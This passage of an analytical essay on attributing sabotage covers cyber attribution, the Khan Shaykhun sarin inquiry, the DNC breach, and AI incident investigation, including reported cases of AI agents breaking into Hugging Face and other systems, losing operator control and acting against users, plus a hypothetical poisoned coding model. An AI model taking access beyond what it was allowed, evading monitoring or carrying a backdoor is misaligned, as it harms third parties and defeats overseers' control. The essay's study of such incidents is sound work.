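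Rid and Buchanan warn that investigators may blame the culprit they expect. In their hypothetical example, Saudi officials discover that a few local Shia activists hacked the state oil company and assume, without evidence, that Iran directed them. Managers at an AI company might assume just as readily that a Chinese-born engineer was working for the Chinese government.

The model is a good guide to what investigators should ask, but it doesn't measure how often they get the answer right. Most of its examples are attributions published by security firms, and few of those led to a trial or confession that could confirm them. Egloff, in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks*, points out that investigators have attributed much of the significant activity, contrary to conventional wisdom. That shows they often reach a conclusion, but not how often they are right. Rid and Buchanan also say that governments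 decide when an attribution is good enough to act on, which leaves the accuser to set the threshold.

### The 2018 guide to cyber attribution

In September 2018, the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence published *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*, which lists four main indicators that American analysts look for. It adds outside reporting from companies, journalists and researchers as a fifth source.

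Tradecraft means the attackers' habits, such as how they enter a network and what they do once inside. The guide treats it as the most important indicator because people find it harder to change habits than tools. Infrastructure means the servers and addresses they use, which they may buy, rent or steal. Malware is the hostile software. Intent is what the attackers seem to want, which analysts judge from the choice of target and the political context. An attacker can imitate any of these indicators, so analysts look for agreement among them.

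The guide also defines levels of confidence, which the general directive on analytic standards does not. High confidence requires evidence beyond reasonable doubt, with no reasonable alternative. Moderate confidence requires clear and convincing evidence, with only circumstantial cases for the alternatives. Low confidence means that more than half the evidence points one way, but significant gaps remain. These definitions are useful, but they blur confidence and likelihood by describing confidence in terms that lawyers use for likelihood.

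Agreement among all four indicators is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the malware, the server addresses and the record of the attackers' habits may all come from one examination of one victim's computers. If that examination was careless, all three could be wrong.

### The sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun

On 4 April 2017, a nerve agent killed around 100 people and injured about 200 more in Khan Shaykhun, a Syrian town outside government control. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) established that it was sarin. A joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations was responsible for identifying the culprit but never visited the town.

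The OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism's *Seventh report* (2017) explains why its team did not visit the town. A jihadist group held it, fighting continued nearby, and a visit might have endangered witnesses. Somebody had also disturbed the crater from which the sarin had spread and filled it with concrete. The team thought a visit would have been useful, but that its value was falling with time and did not justify the danger.

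Instead, investigators listed possible scenarios, including those that governments had proposed, and tested the evidence against each one. Edmond Mulet, who led the team, told the Security Council that there were eight, including one in which somebody had staged the attack to incriminate the government. For this case and a second one involving mustard gas, the team reviewed more than 2,000 photographs and 1,200 videos and interviewed over 30 witnesses. Forensic institutes checked when and where the images were taken. The team required independent sources to corroborate each significant element, and it looked for circular reporting, in which several accounts repeat one original.

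The team concluded that the Syrian government was responsible. According to the United Nations' *Government, ‘Islamic State’ Known to Have Used Gas in Syria*, Mulet said that Syrian aircraft had been in the immediate vicinity and that a bomb falling at high speed had most likely made the crater. The team could not establish what type of aircraft had dropped the bomb, or whether it had flown from the Shayrat airbase, as many suspected. It also did not identify who in the government had given the order.

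The chemical evidence depended least on witnesses. Sarin's main ingredient is a compound called DF, which contains impurities characteristic of how it was made. Syria had surrendered its declared stockpile after joining the chemical weapons treaty in 2013, so laboratories could compare DF from that stockpile with the sarin from Khan Shaykhun. They found that the sarin had very likely been made with DF from the stockpile. The Century Foundation, an American research institute, took this as further evidence that Syria had kept part of a stockpile it had promised to destroy.

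Syria replied that any advanced country could have made the same DF, and Russia denied that the impurities were unique to Syria. Neither country named another source with the same impurities. A more serious limitation is that the chemistry shows where the DF came from, not who dropped the bomb. Rebels could in principle have stolen some before Syria gave up its stockpile. The team needed the evidence about the crater and the aircraft to rule that out.

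Some residents described jets overhead at about the time of the attack, shortly after 6:30 a.m., while others said they had heard none until much later. Syrian officials denied that any of their aircraft had attacked the town. Both the residents and the officials had reasons to distort their accounts, since the residents lived under the rebels and the officials worked for the accused government. The team could not fully reconcile the accounts.

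An annex to the team's findings noted that, according to hospital records, 57 patients appeared to have been admitted to five hospitals before the attack. Another ten had supposedly reached a hospital 125 kilometres away by seven o'clock, which would have been impossible. Someone might have staged the attack and filled in the records too early, or overwhelmed staff might equally have guessed the times afterwards. The team acknowledged that it had not investigated the discrepancy and could not say which explanation was right. It should have investigated, because this was one of the few pieces of evidence for staging, and asking the hospitals how they recorded admissions might have settled the question. Kazakhstan's representative raised the timing in the Security Council.

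Russia, Syria's ally, made several other objections there. Its representative called phrases such as "most likely" unacceptable, and Syria's representative complained that the report used "likely" and "unlikely" 32 times. These objections were weak, because an honest report on uncertain evidence has to use such words. Russia had better reason to complain that nobody had kept an unbroken chain of custody for samples from the town, and that the team had relied on rescue workers sympathetic to the opposition. It also objected that investigators had visited Shayrat without taking samples. Mulet answered that the base covers about ten square kilometres and that they had no information on where to look. Without that information, a clean sample would have meant little, since it could have come from the wrong spot.

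Two facts weaken the complaint about custody. OPCW inspectors had attended autopsies of victims in Turkey, so they did not have to trust anyone in Khan Shaykhun about what had killed those people. Syria itself had handed over samples, reportedly from the crater, which also tested positive for sarin. Tampering by one side is a poor explanation for positive results in samples from both sides of the war.

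Unlike in Corfu, control of the scene was divided. The government's enemies held the crater, so investigators could not treat the concrete as evidence against the government. But the government held the airbase, the flight records and the pilots, so investigators could fairly count its inability to account convincingly for its aircraft as evidence against it.

The evidence that the government was responsible was strong, though not as strong as Mulet's word "unmistakable" suggests. It grew stronger in 2020, when another OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syria's air force had dropped sarin on Ltamenah, a nearby town, twice in the eleven days before the Khan Shaykhun attack. The joint team no longer existed by then, because Russia had vetoed its renewal in November 2017. Syria had rejected the joint team's finding the day after its release, and SANA's *Syria rejects report of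 OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism* (2017) carried the government's claim that the team was following American instructions.

### The breach at the Democratic National Committee

In the spring of 2016, the US Democratic National Committee hired CrowdStrike to investigate an intrusion into its network. CrowdStrike blamed two groups that it linked to Russian intelligence. In July, WikiLeaks published about 20,000 of the committee's emails. Russia has always denied involvement.

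The FBI never took possession of the Democratic National Committee's servers. James Comey, the FBI's director, told senators in January 2017 that agents had asked for access several times and would have preferred it, but the committee said that nobody had asked. The FBI received forensic images of the servers, copies of network traffic logs, and redacted drafts of CrowdStrike's reports. A forensic image is a complete copy of what a machine stores, and investigators normally work from one even when they have the machine, so not having the servers mattered less than critics supposed. But the FBI had to trust that CrowdStrike, which the committee was paying, had chosen the right machines and copied them faithfully.

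Shawn Henry, a senior executive at CrowdStrike, told a House committee in December 2017 that the firm had found data prepared for removal but no direct evidence that the data had left the network. Hackers might therefore have been inside the network while somebody else leaked the emails.

Supporters of a rival theory said that an insider had leaked the DNC's files. Julian Assange, the founder of WikiLeaks, hinted that the source was Seth Rich, a DNC employee who had been shot dead in Washington in July 2016. In 2017 a group of former intelligence officers made a technical argument for an inside leak. They calculated from timestamps that files released by "Guccifer 2.0", an online persona that claimed credit for the hack, had been copied at about 23 megabytes a second. They thought this was too fast for an internet transfer and concluded that an insider had used a USB drive.

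The calculation doesn't support that conclusion. The timestamps show when somebody last copied the files, which a hacker could have done on his own computer long after stealing them. The files also weren't the emails WikiLeaks had published. An investigator would expect such timestamps whether the culprit was an insider or a hacker, so the likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Better evidence emerged in July 2018, when a US grand jury indicted twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Keitner's *Attribution by Indictment* counts ten American indictments that year that implicated foreign states in hacking. None of the twelve has stood trial, so no court has tested the charges. But the indictment and the 2019 report by Robert Mueller, the special counsel who brought the charges, describe several kinds of evidence that did not come from CrowdStrike.

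According to prosecutors, payment records showed that money from the same cryptocurrency account paid to register DCLeaks, a website that published stolen Democratic documents, and to rent a server linked to the deceptive emails that the hackers had sent to their targets. Prosecutors also said that someone using a Moscow server managed by a GRU unit had searched for English phrases a few hours before they appeared in Guccifer 2.0's first post, in which he introduced himself as a lone hacker.

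Messages between Guccifer 2.0 and WikiLeaks count against the theory that Rich leaked the material from inside. On 14 July 2016, four days after Rich died, Guccifer 2.0 sent WikiLeaks an encrypted file with instructions for downloading an archive. WikiLeaks confirmed on 18 July that it had the archive. Mueller could not rule out that intermediaries had also delivered material by hand, but a leak by Rich would not explain why WikiLeaks was still arranging to receive an archive from someone else after his death.

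The Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported in 2018 that Dutch intelligence had been inside the network of one of the two Russian groups since 2014 and had watched it attack American targets. If true, this is valuable evidence because the Dutch had their own access and no role in American politics. But the report relies on anonymous sources and concerns a different group from the GRU officers accused of releasing the emails.

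People who doubt the attribution can still object that prosecutors did not explain how they knew about the Moscow searches, so the public has to take them on trust. But the inside leak is the better explanation only if the payments, the messages and the Dutch report are all wrong or irrelevant. The same case shows how circumstantial accusations can go badly wrong. Rich's accusers also had a story that seemed to fit together, and they named a dead man who couldn't reply, as the Navy had done with Hartwig. Fox News published an article linking Rich to WikiLeaks in 2017, withdrew it a week later, and eventually settled with his family.

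### What makes lines of evidence independent

The strength of this position depends on whether the lines of evidence are independent. Two items are independent if, once the culprit is known, learning that one is misleading would not make the other more likely to mislead. A cryptocurrency company's payment record and a Dutch intelligence report on a Russian network come close to this, because nothing that might corrupt the company's accounts would also give Dutch spies a false picture of the network.

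The security firms that confirmed CrowdStrike's conclusion were less independent, because they relied on material from CrowdStrike. They could usefully check its reasoning for errors, but could not have discovered whether the malware samples were mislabelled or came from outside the DNC's network.

When experts all rely on the same source, their agreement can provide only limited evidence, however many of them take part. Suppose that, if Russia was innocent, there was a 5 per cent chance (an invented figure) that faulty samples would make it look guilty to anyone who examined them. Even if every expert is certain to blame Russia when it is guilty, the combined likelihood ratio can't exceed 1 divided by 0.05, which is 20. That limit applies even to a hundred reports on the same samples, whereas three independent reports with a ratio of 9 each would give 729.

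Shared sources are easy to miss because the evidence often looks varied. At Khan Shaykhun, the videos, the hospital records and many of the witnesses all came from areas that the government's opponents controlled. Someone able to stage an attack there might have influenced all three, so the chemical comparison and the samples that the Syrian government supplied were especially important. Evidence that a party supplies against its own interest is especially useful because a conspiracy among its opponents can't explain it.

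Investigators can also become a shared source. If an analyst knows that colleagues suspect a particular person, her agreement adds little to the case, even if she examines new evidence. Her opinion would be more informative if she were given the evidence without the suspect's name.

An AI company that suspects an engineer of corrupting a model might have a sign-in log, a security alert and a chart of unusual activity, all pointing to his account. If software generated the alert and the chart from the sign-in log, the company has only one piece of evidence. Statements from four teammates may also amount to one if all four had read the same accusation in the company chat. For a second line of evidence, investigators would need records that someone else made for another purpose, such as the cloud provider's bills, the building's door records or data from the engineer's phone.

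## The case for acting before the culprit is known

Finding a second line of evidence can take months, and some inquiries never find one. People who hold the third position say the most urgent decisions don't depend on finding one. An organisation can stop the harm, repair the weakness that allowed it and compensate the victims without knowing who was responsible. Dismissal, prosecution and retaliation require an identified culprit, but they can usually wait.

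In the autumn of 1982, seven people in the Chicago area died after taking Tylenol painkiller capsules that somebody had filled with cyanide. The manufacturer, Johnson & Johnson, recalled about 31 million bottles within days, and the US Food and Drug Administration soon required tamper-resistant packaging. A man who had demanded $1 million to stop the killings went to prison for attempted extortion, but nobody has stood trial for the murders. The victims' families sued the company, which settled in 1991 while maintaining that it could not have anticipated the crime.

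The new packaging did not prevent all tampering. In 1986 a woman in New York State died from cyanide in a Tylenol capsule sold in that packaging, and the company stopped selling the capsules over the counter. But if the company had waited for the police to identify the 1982 killer, the old bottles would have stayed on the shelves.

Much the same would be true of a corrupted AI model. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes a scenario in which Chinese intelligence poisons the training data of an AI model that writes software. For nine months, the model slips exploitable flaws into American code. Once researchers discover this, everyone who used the model has to treat nine months of code as suspect, and would have to even if the culprit were a criminal gang or a resentful engineer. AI control, one of the defences that Banerjee and Aarne recommend, starts from the premise that nobody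 may ever be certain a model is sound, and concentrates on detecting and blocking harmful behaviour while the model is in use.

A short calculation shows why suspicion can be enough for some decisions. Let *p* be the probability that someone is using a particular account for sabotage, *L* the loss that the company avoids by suspending a guilty account, and *C* the cost of suspending an innocent one. Suspension is worthwhile when *pL* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means when

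*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If wrongly suspending an engineer's account for a day costs $5,000, and leaving a saboteur with access for that day costs $1 million on average, the company should suspend the account when the probability of sabotage is above about 0.5 per cent. The same formula gives a much higher threshold for a criminal conviction. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone wrote that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction (*C*) is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal (*L*), the threshold is 10/11, or about 91 per cent.

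The low threshold for suspension makes sense only if the company can easily undo a suspension. But colleagues will notice who has lost access and may take it as an accusation. Suspending everyone with the same access, on full pay, costs more but singles nobody out.

Acting quickly can also destroy evidence. Engineers who wipe and rebuild a compromised server erase the traces on it, much as the Iowa's crews lost evidence when they threw debris overboard. Engineers can mostly avoid this by disconnecting the server and copying it first.

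A harder problem is that some repairs work only against certain culprits. Changing every password locks out an outsider who stole one, but an employee will be given the new password. Until the company knows which it is dealing with, it needs measures that work against both, such as requiring two people to approve any change to a training run.

### Accident investigation

Aviation has the best-developed system for finding causes without assigning blame. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the main treaty on civil aviation, the sole purpose of investigating an accident is to prevent others. Police and courts deal with blame and liability separately. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, an independent federal agency, investigates crashes, and federal law bars the use of its reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

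One reason for the separation is that pilots and mechanics who fear punishment are less likely to admit mistakes. Another is that most accidents have several causes, and blaming one person can leave the others unaddressed. The accusation against Hartwig, for example, left the problem with the Iowa's powder in place.

Air accident investigation depends on a kind of access to evidence that nobody outside an AI company has to the company's own evidence. The NTSB can take custody of the wreckage, and federal rules require the airline to preserve it, along with the flight recorders and maintenance records, until investigators arrive. The airline and the manufacturer contribute technical staff to the inquiry, but they can't appoint lawyers or insurers to represent them.

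This separation is harder to maintain when an act may have been deliberate. On 31 October 1999, EgyptAir Flight 990 dived into the Atlantic, killing all 217 people aboard. The NTSB concluded in 2002 that the relief first officer's movements of the flight controls caused the crash, but did not determine why he had made them. Egyptian investigators rejected this finding and blamed a mechanical fault. Although the NTSB had left open whether the first officer meant to crash the plane, most readers thought it had named a culprit. American law provides for this difficulty by giving the FBI the lead if the attorney general decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime.

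### METR's proposal for AI incidents

According to its *Updates*, METR proposed something similar for AI companies on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. As The Decoder summarises it, companies would log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious ones in depth, with independent researchers leading the work or at least reviewing it closely. METR had already documented 44 incidents at four large developers in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

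Researchers investigating an incident would first try to establish which models took part, under what conditions, with which safeguards switched on, and how the agent's reasoning changed. They would also ask whether the agent had tried to deceive people, whether copies of the model had colluded, and whether the agent would have done something worse in other circumstances.

Then they would look for the root cause, asking whether the behaviour had appeared suddenly and whether particular rounds of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, had encouraged it. They would also check whether the developer's planned fixes would remove the cause.

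METR wants researchers to have complete transcripts, interview staff and run the models themselves. Running the models would let them recreate the situation and change one detail at a time. They could also run automated classifiers over the training data to count how often similar behaviour had occurred during training. METR further suggests ablation tests, in which developers remove part of the training data to see whether the behaviour changes.

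An inquiry that assigns no blame can investigate an AI agent's "motives", as METR calls them, as far as the evidence allows. Asking why an agent acted leads to a defect that engineers may be able to repair, rather than towards blame, as it would with a person. But the proposal is designed for cases in which the agent acted on its own. If an employee or an intruder had secretly instructed it, the best evidence would be in sign-in records and messages. Investigators should rule out secret instructions before they explain the agent's behaviour by its training.

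METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months, and that a narrower one could establish basic facts sooner. Its August inquiry at OpenAI was of the narrower kind. It concentrated on the week of 7 to 13 July and did not cover OpenAI's investigation process or planned repairs, so it gives the public no independent assessment of whether the repairs will work.

Preparing for outside review can reveal incidents before the reviewers have read anything. Anthropic used an AI agent to search about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In August, while assembling material for METR, staff discovered transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026.

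The proposal has no legal force, so a company can refuse its terms. METR also has an interest in its adoption, since it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026, partly to investigate incidents. That is a reason to have more than one organisation able to do the work. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a letter in July 2026 asking for a thorough investigation, supported by independent auditors, to help the US government decide what to do next.

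### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the Hugging Face attack and other incidents. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by a state over the cyberattacks. No employee is a named defendant. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) lists the defendants as OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI Group PBC and 100 "Does", placeholders for parties the state may identify later.

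California's first claim is under its Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The state alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and let its agents enter other people's systems. The second claim is public nuisance, which means harming or endangering a community or a considerable number of people. The state argues that the potential harm from unsafe testing outweighs its social value.

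Both claims concern the company's choices, so the state doesn't have to show which agent did what, or why. The Los Angeles Times article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) quotes Bonta's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" on the grounds that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The reasoning resembles that of the Corfu Channel judgment, which held Albania responsible although nobody knew who had laid the mines.

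OpenAI could still raise attribution as a defence by arguing that an intruder or an employee steered the agents and that it had not foreseen this. That would be hard to argue, because the company itself has described the attack as a case of agents taking dangerous actions "that no human directed".

California says OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. According to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026), the state claims this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. The public figure may be 27, but that number may not come from the complaint. The Stochastic Parrot's *California's OpenAI Lawsuit* (2026), a machine-written comparison of press coverage, attributes it to the news outlet NOTUS.

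Even if both numbers are right, they don't show that OpenAI hid more than 50 attacks. The company reported the 80 cases itself, and some may have been minor escapes that never reached anyone else's computers. One public disclosure may also cover several losses of control. A list of the 80, with dates and consequences, would settle most of this. Bonta's office says OpenAI has not answered its detailed questions.

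OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said that the company has engaged constructively with the attorney general and that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), he pointed to the company's technical and independent reports, stronger safeguards and a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour. If every lab has the problem, OpenAI may not have been unusually careless, but it is also harder to call the attack unforeseeable.

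California is seeking court orders changing how OpenAI works, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation, the two named companies would together owe $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total could be far larger if the court counted a violation for every person a misleading statement reached, as California courts have done in some consumer cases.

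No court has ruled on any of these claims, and it is unclear how far liability could extend if no culprit had to be identified. Mint's *Trouble mounts for OpenAI* reports that a group of nonprofits sued OpenAI, Google, SpaceX, Anthropic and others a week earlier, using California's unfair-practices laws to try to stop them from developing more advanced models at all.

### Duties to report incidents and preserve evidence

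A lawsuit comes after the harm, and usually after the company has decided what to disclose. Reporting laws are meant to give governments the facts sooner. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework for catastrophic risks, which Fortune (2026) describes as incidents causing more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

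The definition of such an incident is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or bodily injury. A model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring counts only if it does so outside a test designed to provoke the deception and materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent's break-in at another company could therefore fall outside the duty if nobody was injured. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours after a developer determines that an incident has occurred.

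Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to document serious incidents and report them "without undue delay". Under a voluntary code of practice that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, a first report is due within two days if a critical service suffers serious and irreversible disruption, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach.

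None of these laws generally requires a frontier developer to preserve the logs, checkpoints and transcripts of an incident. American rules impose a comparable duty after an aircraft crash. SB 53 makes companies keep unredacted copies of the documents they publish. The EU code asks signatories to keep documentation of what they gathered about an incident for at least five years, but that may not include every raw record. The AI Act comes closer for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or medical care. After an incident, the provider must inform the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later inquiry into the causes. The EU has postponed most of the high-risk rules to December 2027 or later.

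American companies do have to preserve relevant evidence once they can reasonably expect a lawsuit, and courts can punish those that destroy it. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced that 15 states had joined in demanding answers, after which OpenAI could hardly have claimed that it expected no lawsuit. But most incidents attract no such attention, and a system that automatically deletes its logs after 30 days may erase the evidence before anyone thinks of suing.

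The company is also the first to judge what is reportable. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but did not disclose it. OpenAI later said this was not a security incident. A duty to preserve records of every unexplained loss of control, reportable or not, would let others check such judgements.

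### Retaliation between states

A government that retaliates has to choose a target. If it takes countermeasures based on its own assessment of the facts and targets the wrong state, it commits a wrongful act under the international law of state responsibility, even if the mistake was honest.

In April 1988, a mine nearly sank the American frigate Samuel B. Roberts in the Persian Gulf. Four days later, American forces attacked Iranian oil platforms. The United States argued that Iran had laid the mine, because other mines found nearby had serial numbers matching those of mines on an Iranian ship that American forces had caught minelaying the year before. In 2003, 15 years after the American attack, the International Court of Justice called this evidence "highly suggestive, but not conclusive" and rejected the claim of self-defence, partly for that reason.

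AI could create many more of these decisions. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, sets out a theory of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that built AI far beyond human ability might dominate its rivals, or lose control of the system and endanger everyone. Its rivals would sabotage the project first to prevent either outcome. If every state expects this, none should make the attempt. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that the great powers are already in roughly this position.

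Their ladder of escalation begins with spying and moves to covert sabotage, in which insiders tamper with a model or its training data, or hackers degrade the training. Open cyberattacks on cooling systems or power plants come next, and physical attacks on data centres come last.

Covert sabotage works best when it looks like an ordinary failure. The victim may dismiss an attack as an accident and miss the warning, or retaliate after mistaking an accident for sabotage. To illustrate the second danger with invented figures, suppose that two rival states have 40 serious, unexplained training failures between them each year, and that each failure has a 1 per cent chance of being mistaken for an attack. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one such mistake in a year is about 33 per cent.

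In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold makes the related objection that states would have to know how close their rivals were to superintelligence. The number of chips or data centres is a poor guide if a breakthrough in method lets a smaller project catch up. A state will act too late if it underestimates its rival and may attack a harmless project if it overestimates it.

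*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates some of this. It recommends that states make the steps of the ladder clear to one another, so that nobody misreads a limited attack. It also recommends that they distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary uses of AI, and proposes having AI systems inspect projects, which could confirm what a project was doing without revealing its secrets. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja later defended the theory against its critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), arguing that states can deter one another without perfect knowledge of each other's projects.

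These replies address the difficulty of observing a rival's progress better than the risk of mistaking accidents for sabotage. Inspectors might well establish that a project is large and advancing quickly. But if every government knows that its rivals are ready to sabotage its training runs, each unexplained failure will look more suspicious. Clear signals are also hard to combine with covert sabotage, which depends on the victim's uncertainty.

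Banerjee and Aarne think states are unlikely to sabotage AI models at present capability levels, which gives some reason for restraint, though they expect this to change if AI becomes central to weapons. They also consider a loss of performance relatively easy to detect with ordinary tests. Those tests would show that something had gone wrong, but not whether a foreign state, an employee or a software fault was responsible. A government can still have the training run restored from an earlier checkpoint, tighten security and question a rival state privately, even if it has not correctly identified the culprit.

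### Decisions and the proof they need

The table lists six decisions, roughly from the least harmful to get wrong to the most. Where the law sets no standard, the entry gives the standard that the size of that harm seems to justify.

| Decision | Is a named culprit necessary? | Proof needed | Cost of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend access | No, only an account or a group of accounts | Reasonable suspicion, or less if the possible damage is great | Lost work and some suspicion of innocent staff, mostly reversible if the company restores access quickly |
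| Dismiss an employee | Yes | No legal minimum in most of the United States; in fairness, at least the balance of probabilities, after the employee has seen the evidence and replied | A lost career for an innocent person, while the real culprit or fault remains |
| Sue the responsible organisation | No, if its own conduct was unlawful | Balance of probabilities in most civil claims | Legal costs, unjustified penalties and possibly the loss of useful research |
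| Prosecute a person | Yes | Probable cause to charge in the United States; proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict | Prison for an innocent person, and lasting damage to reputation even after an acquittal |
| Accuse a state publicly | Yes, at the level of the state | No agreed legal standard; Eichensehr's minimum is about the balance of probabilities, with evidence that outsiders can check | A diplomatic crisis, and less belief in later accusations that are true |
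| Retaliate against a state | Yes, including who directed the act | Close to certainty, from independent sources, that the act was deliberate and that the state was responsible | An unlawful attack on an innocent state, and possibly war |

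## Can conflicting intelligence and witness accounts be weighed reliably?

When a decision does require a named culprit, investigators often have to identify one from conflicting accounts. People who would accept circumstantial evidence assume that careful analysts can tell which accounts to trust. Supporters of the strict view doubt that analysts can do this reliably unless outsiders check their work. Intelligence agencies have developed methods for this, and psychologists have tested some of them on working analysts.

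### The analysis of competing hypotheses

The best-known method is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, which Heuer developed for intelligence analysts and describes in the chapter of that name in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999). He thought most analysts pick the explanation that seems most likely and stop once they find plenty of evidence that fits it, without noticing that the same evidence fits other explanations. In his eight-step method, analysts have to compare all the explanations at once.

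Suppose an AI company finds that its coding model keeps inserting the same security flaw. A former engineer says a colleague, Daniel, boasted of planting it, and Daniel denies this.

The analysts first list every reasonable explanation, preferably in a group whose members think differently. Daniel may have planted the flaw, someone else may have used his account, the former engineer may have planted it and blamed Daniel, or the flaw may have entered the training data by accident. Heuer tells analysts to reject an explanation only when they have evidence against it, not because they lack evidence for it. He is especially concerned about deception, since a competent deceiver leaves little sign of it.

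Next they list the evidence, including their own assumptions and anything they would expect to see but don't. They draw a table with the explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and mark, row by row, whether the item fits each explanation. An item that fits them all equally well has a likelihood ratio of 1, or in Heuer's terms no diagnostic value. Daniel's account changed the training data that month, but if he changes the data every month, this fits all four explanations equally well.

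In the fourth step, the analysts reword any explanation that has proved vague and set aside evidence that doesn't help distinguish between the explanations. They then work down the columns and judge each explanation as a whole, concentrating on the evidence against it. The most likely explanation is usually the one with the least evidence against it, even if a rival has more in its favour. If a model trained before either engineer joined the company has the same flaw, that should outweigh accounts of Daniel's temper, however many there are.

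In the sixth step, the analysts ask how the conclusion would change if the most important evidence were wrong, so someone should check that the older model really is older. They then report how likely each explanation is and state which future findings would change their minds. Heuer has the analysts make the final judgement themselves instead of reading it off the table.

Heuer also says that an analyst tempted to write "there is no evidence that" should first ask whether any evidence would be visible if the claim were true. Before India tested nuclear weapons in May 1998, American agencies had reported no indication that it would do so soon, but a country hiding its preparations would leave little evidence.

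Unlike Bayes' rule, counting the evidence against each explanation leaves out how likely the explanation was to begin with. It also leaves out supporting evidence, including the occasional item that would be almost impossible under any other explanation.

### Grading the source and the report

Analysts also need to decide how far to trust each item, and many agencies use a two-part code to record this. British naval intelligence devised it around the start of the Second World War, and NATO countries still use versions of it. A letter grades the source's record, from A for completely reliable to E for unreliable. A number grades the particular report, from 1 for confirmed by other sources to 5 for improbable. Analysts use F when they cannot judge the source and 6 when they cannot judge the report.

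The two grades are separate because a reliable source can pass on a false rumour. An informant who has been right for years but is repeating office gossip might receive B4, while a known liar whose story matches the building's door records might receive E2. Many witnesses have no track record to grade. Investigators of the Khan Shaykhun attack, for example, had to judge residents' conflicting memories of jets mainly by comparing them with other evidence.

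In practice, analysts have trouble keeping the two grades separate. US Army researchers found in the 1960s that nearly nine in ten pairs of grades matched (A with 1, B with 2 and so on), which suggests that people were often making one judgement and recording it twice. More recently, researchers showed pairs of grades to about 50 professional analysts in two experiments and asked how likely the information was to be accurate. When the grades conflicted, as with a reliable source and a doubtful report, the analysts disagreed more with one another and were less consistent when they saw the same pair again. The code is therefore least dependable in the cases that its designers separated the grades to handle.

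The top grade for a report can also mislead, because it doesn't show whether anyone has checked that the confirming sources are independent. An AI company that used the grading code would need to record both how trustworthy each witness seemed and where they got their information.

### Tests on working analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, tested Heuer's method on 50 British analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. They randomly assigned half to a half-day of training in the method and told those analysts to use it. The other half received the training only after the experiment.

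Each analyst had to work out which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5, 20, 30 and 45 per cent of the population. The analysts had 12 facts about the man, such as his age group and the languages he spoke, and knew what percentage of each tribe had each characteristic. They could assume that all this information was true. By Bayes' rule, the probability that he belonged to the Conda, the second-largest tribe, was 46 per cent, and the probability that he belonged to the largest was 31 per cent.

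| What the analysts did | Trained in the method | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how useful each item of evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Tested how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Used the sizes of the tribes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 who could be assessed |
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 who answered |

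The training improved some habits but did not make the answers noticeably more accurate. Random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time, so neither group did well. Only five of the trained analysts followed Heuer's central rule and relied solely on the evidence against each tribe, while 19 added up the evidence for and against.

With so few people, the experiment could have missed even a difference of 20 percentage points in accuracy. The problem was also unusually tidy. Dhami and colleagues argue that a method that doesn't help with an easy problem is unlikely to help with a messy one. Their argument is only partly convincing, because they gave participants the four possible answers. Heuer's first step is meant to stop analysts from overlooking an explanation, and the participants didn't need to think of any.

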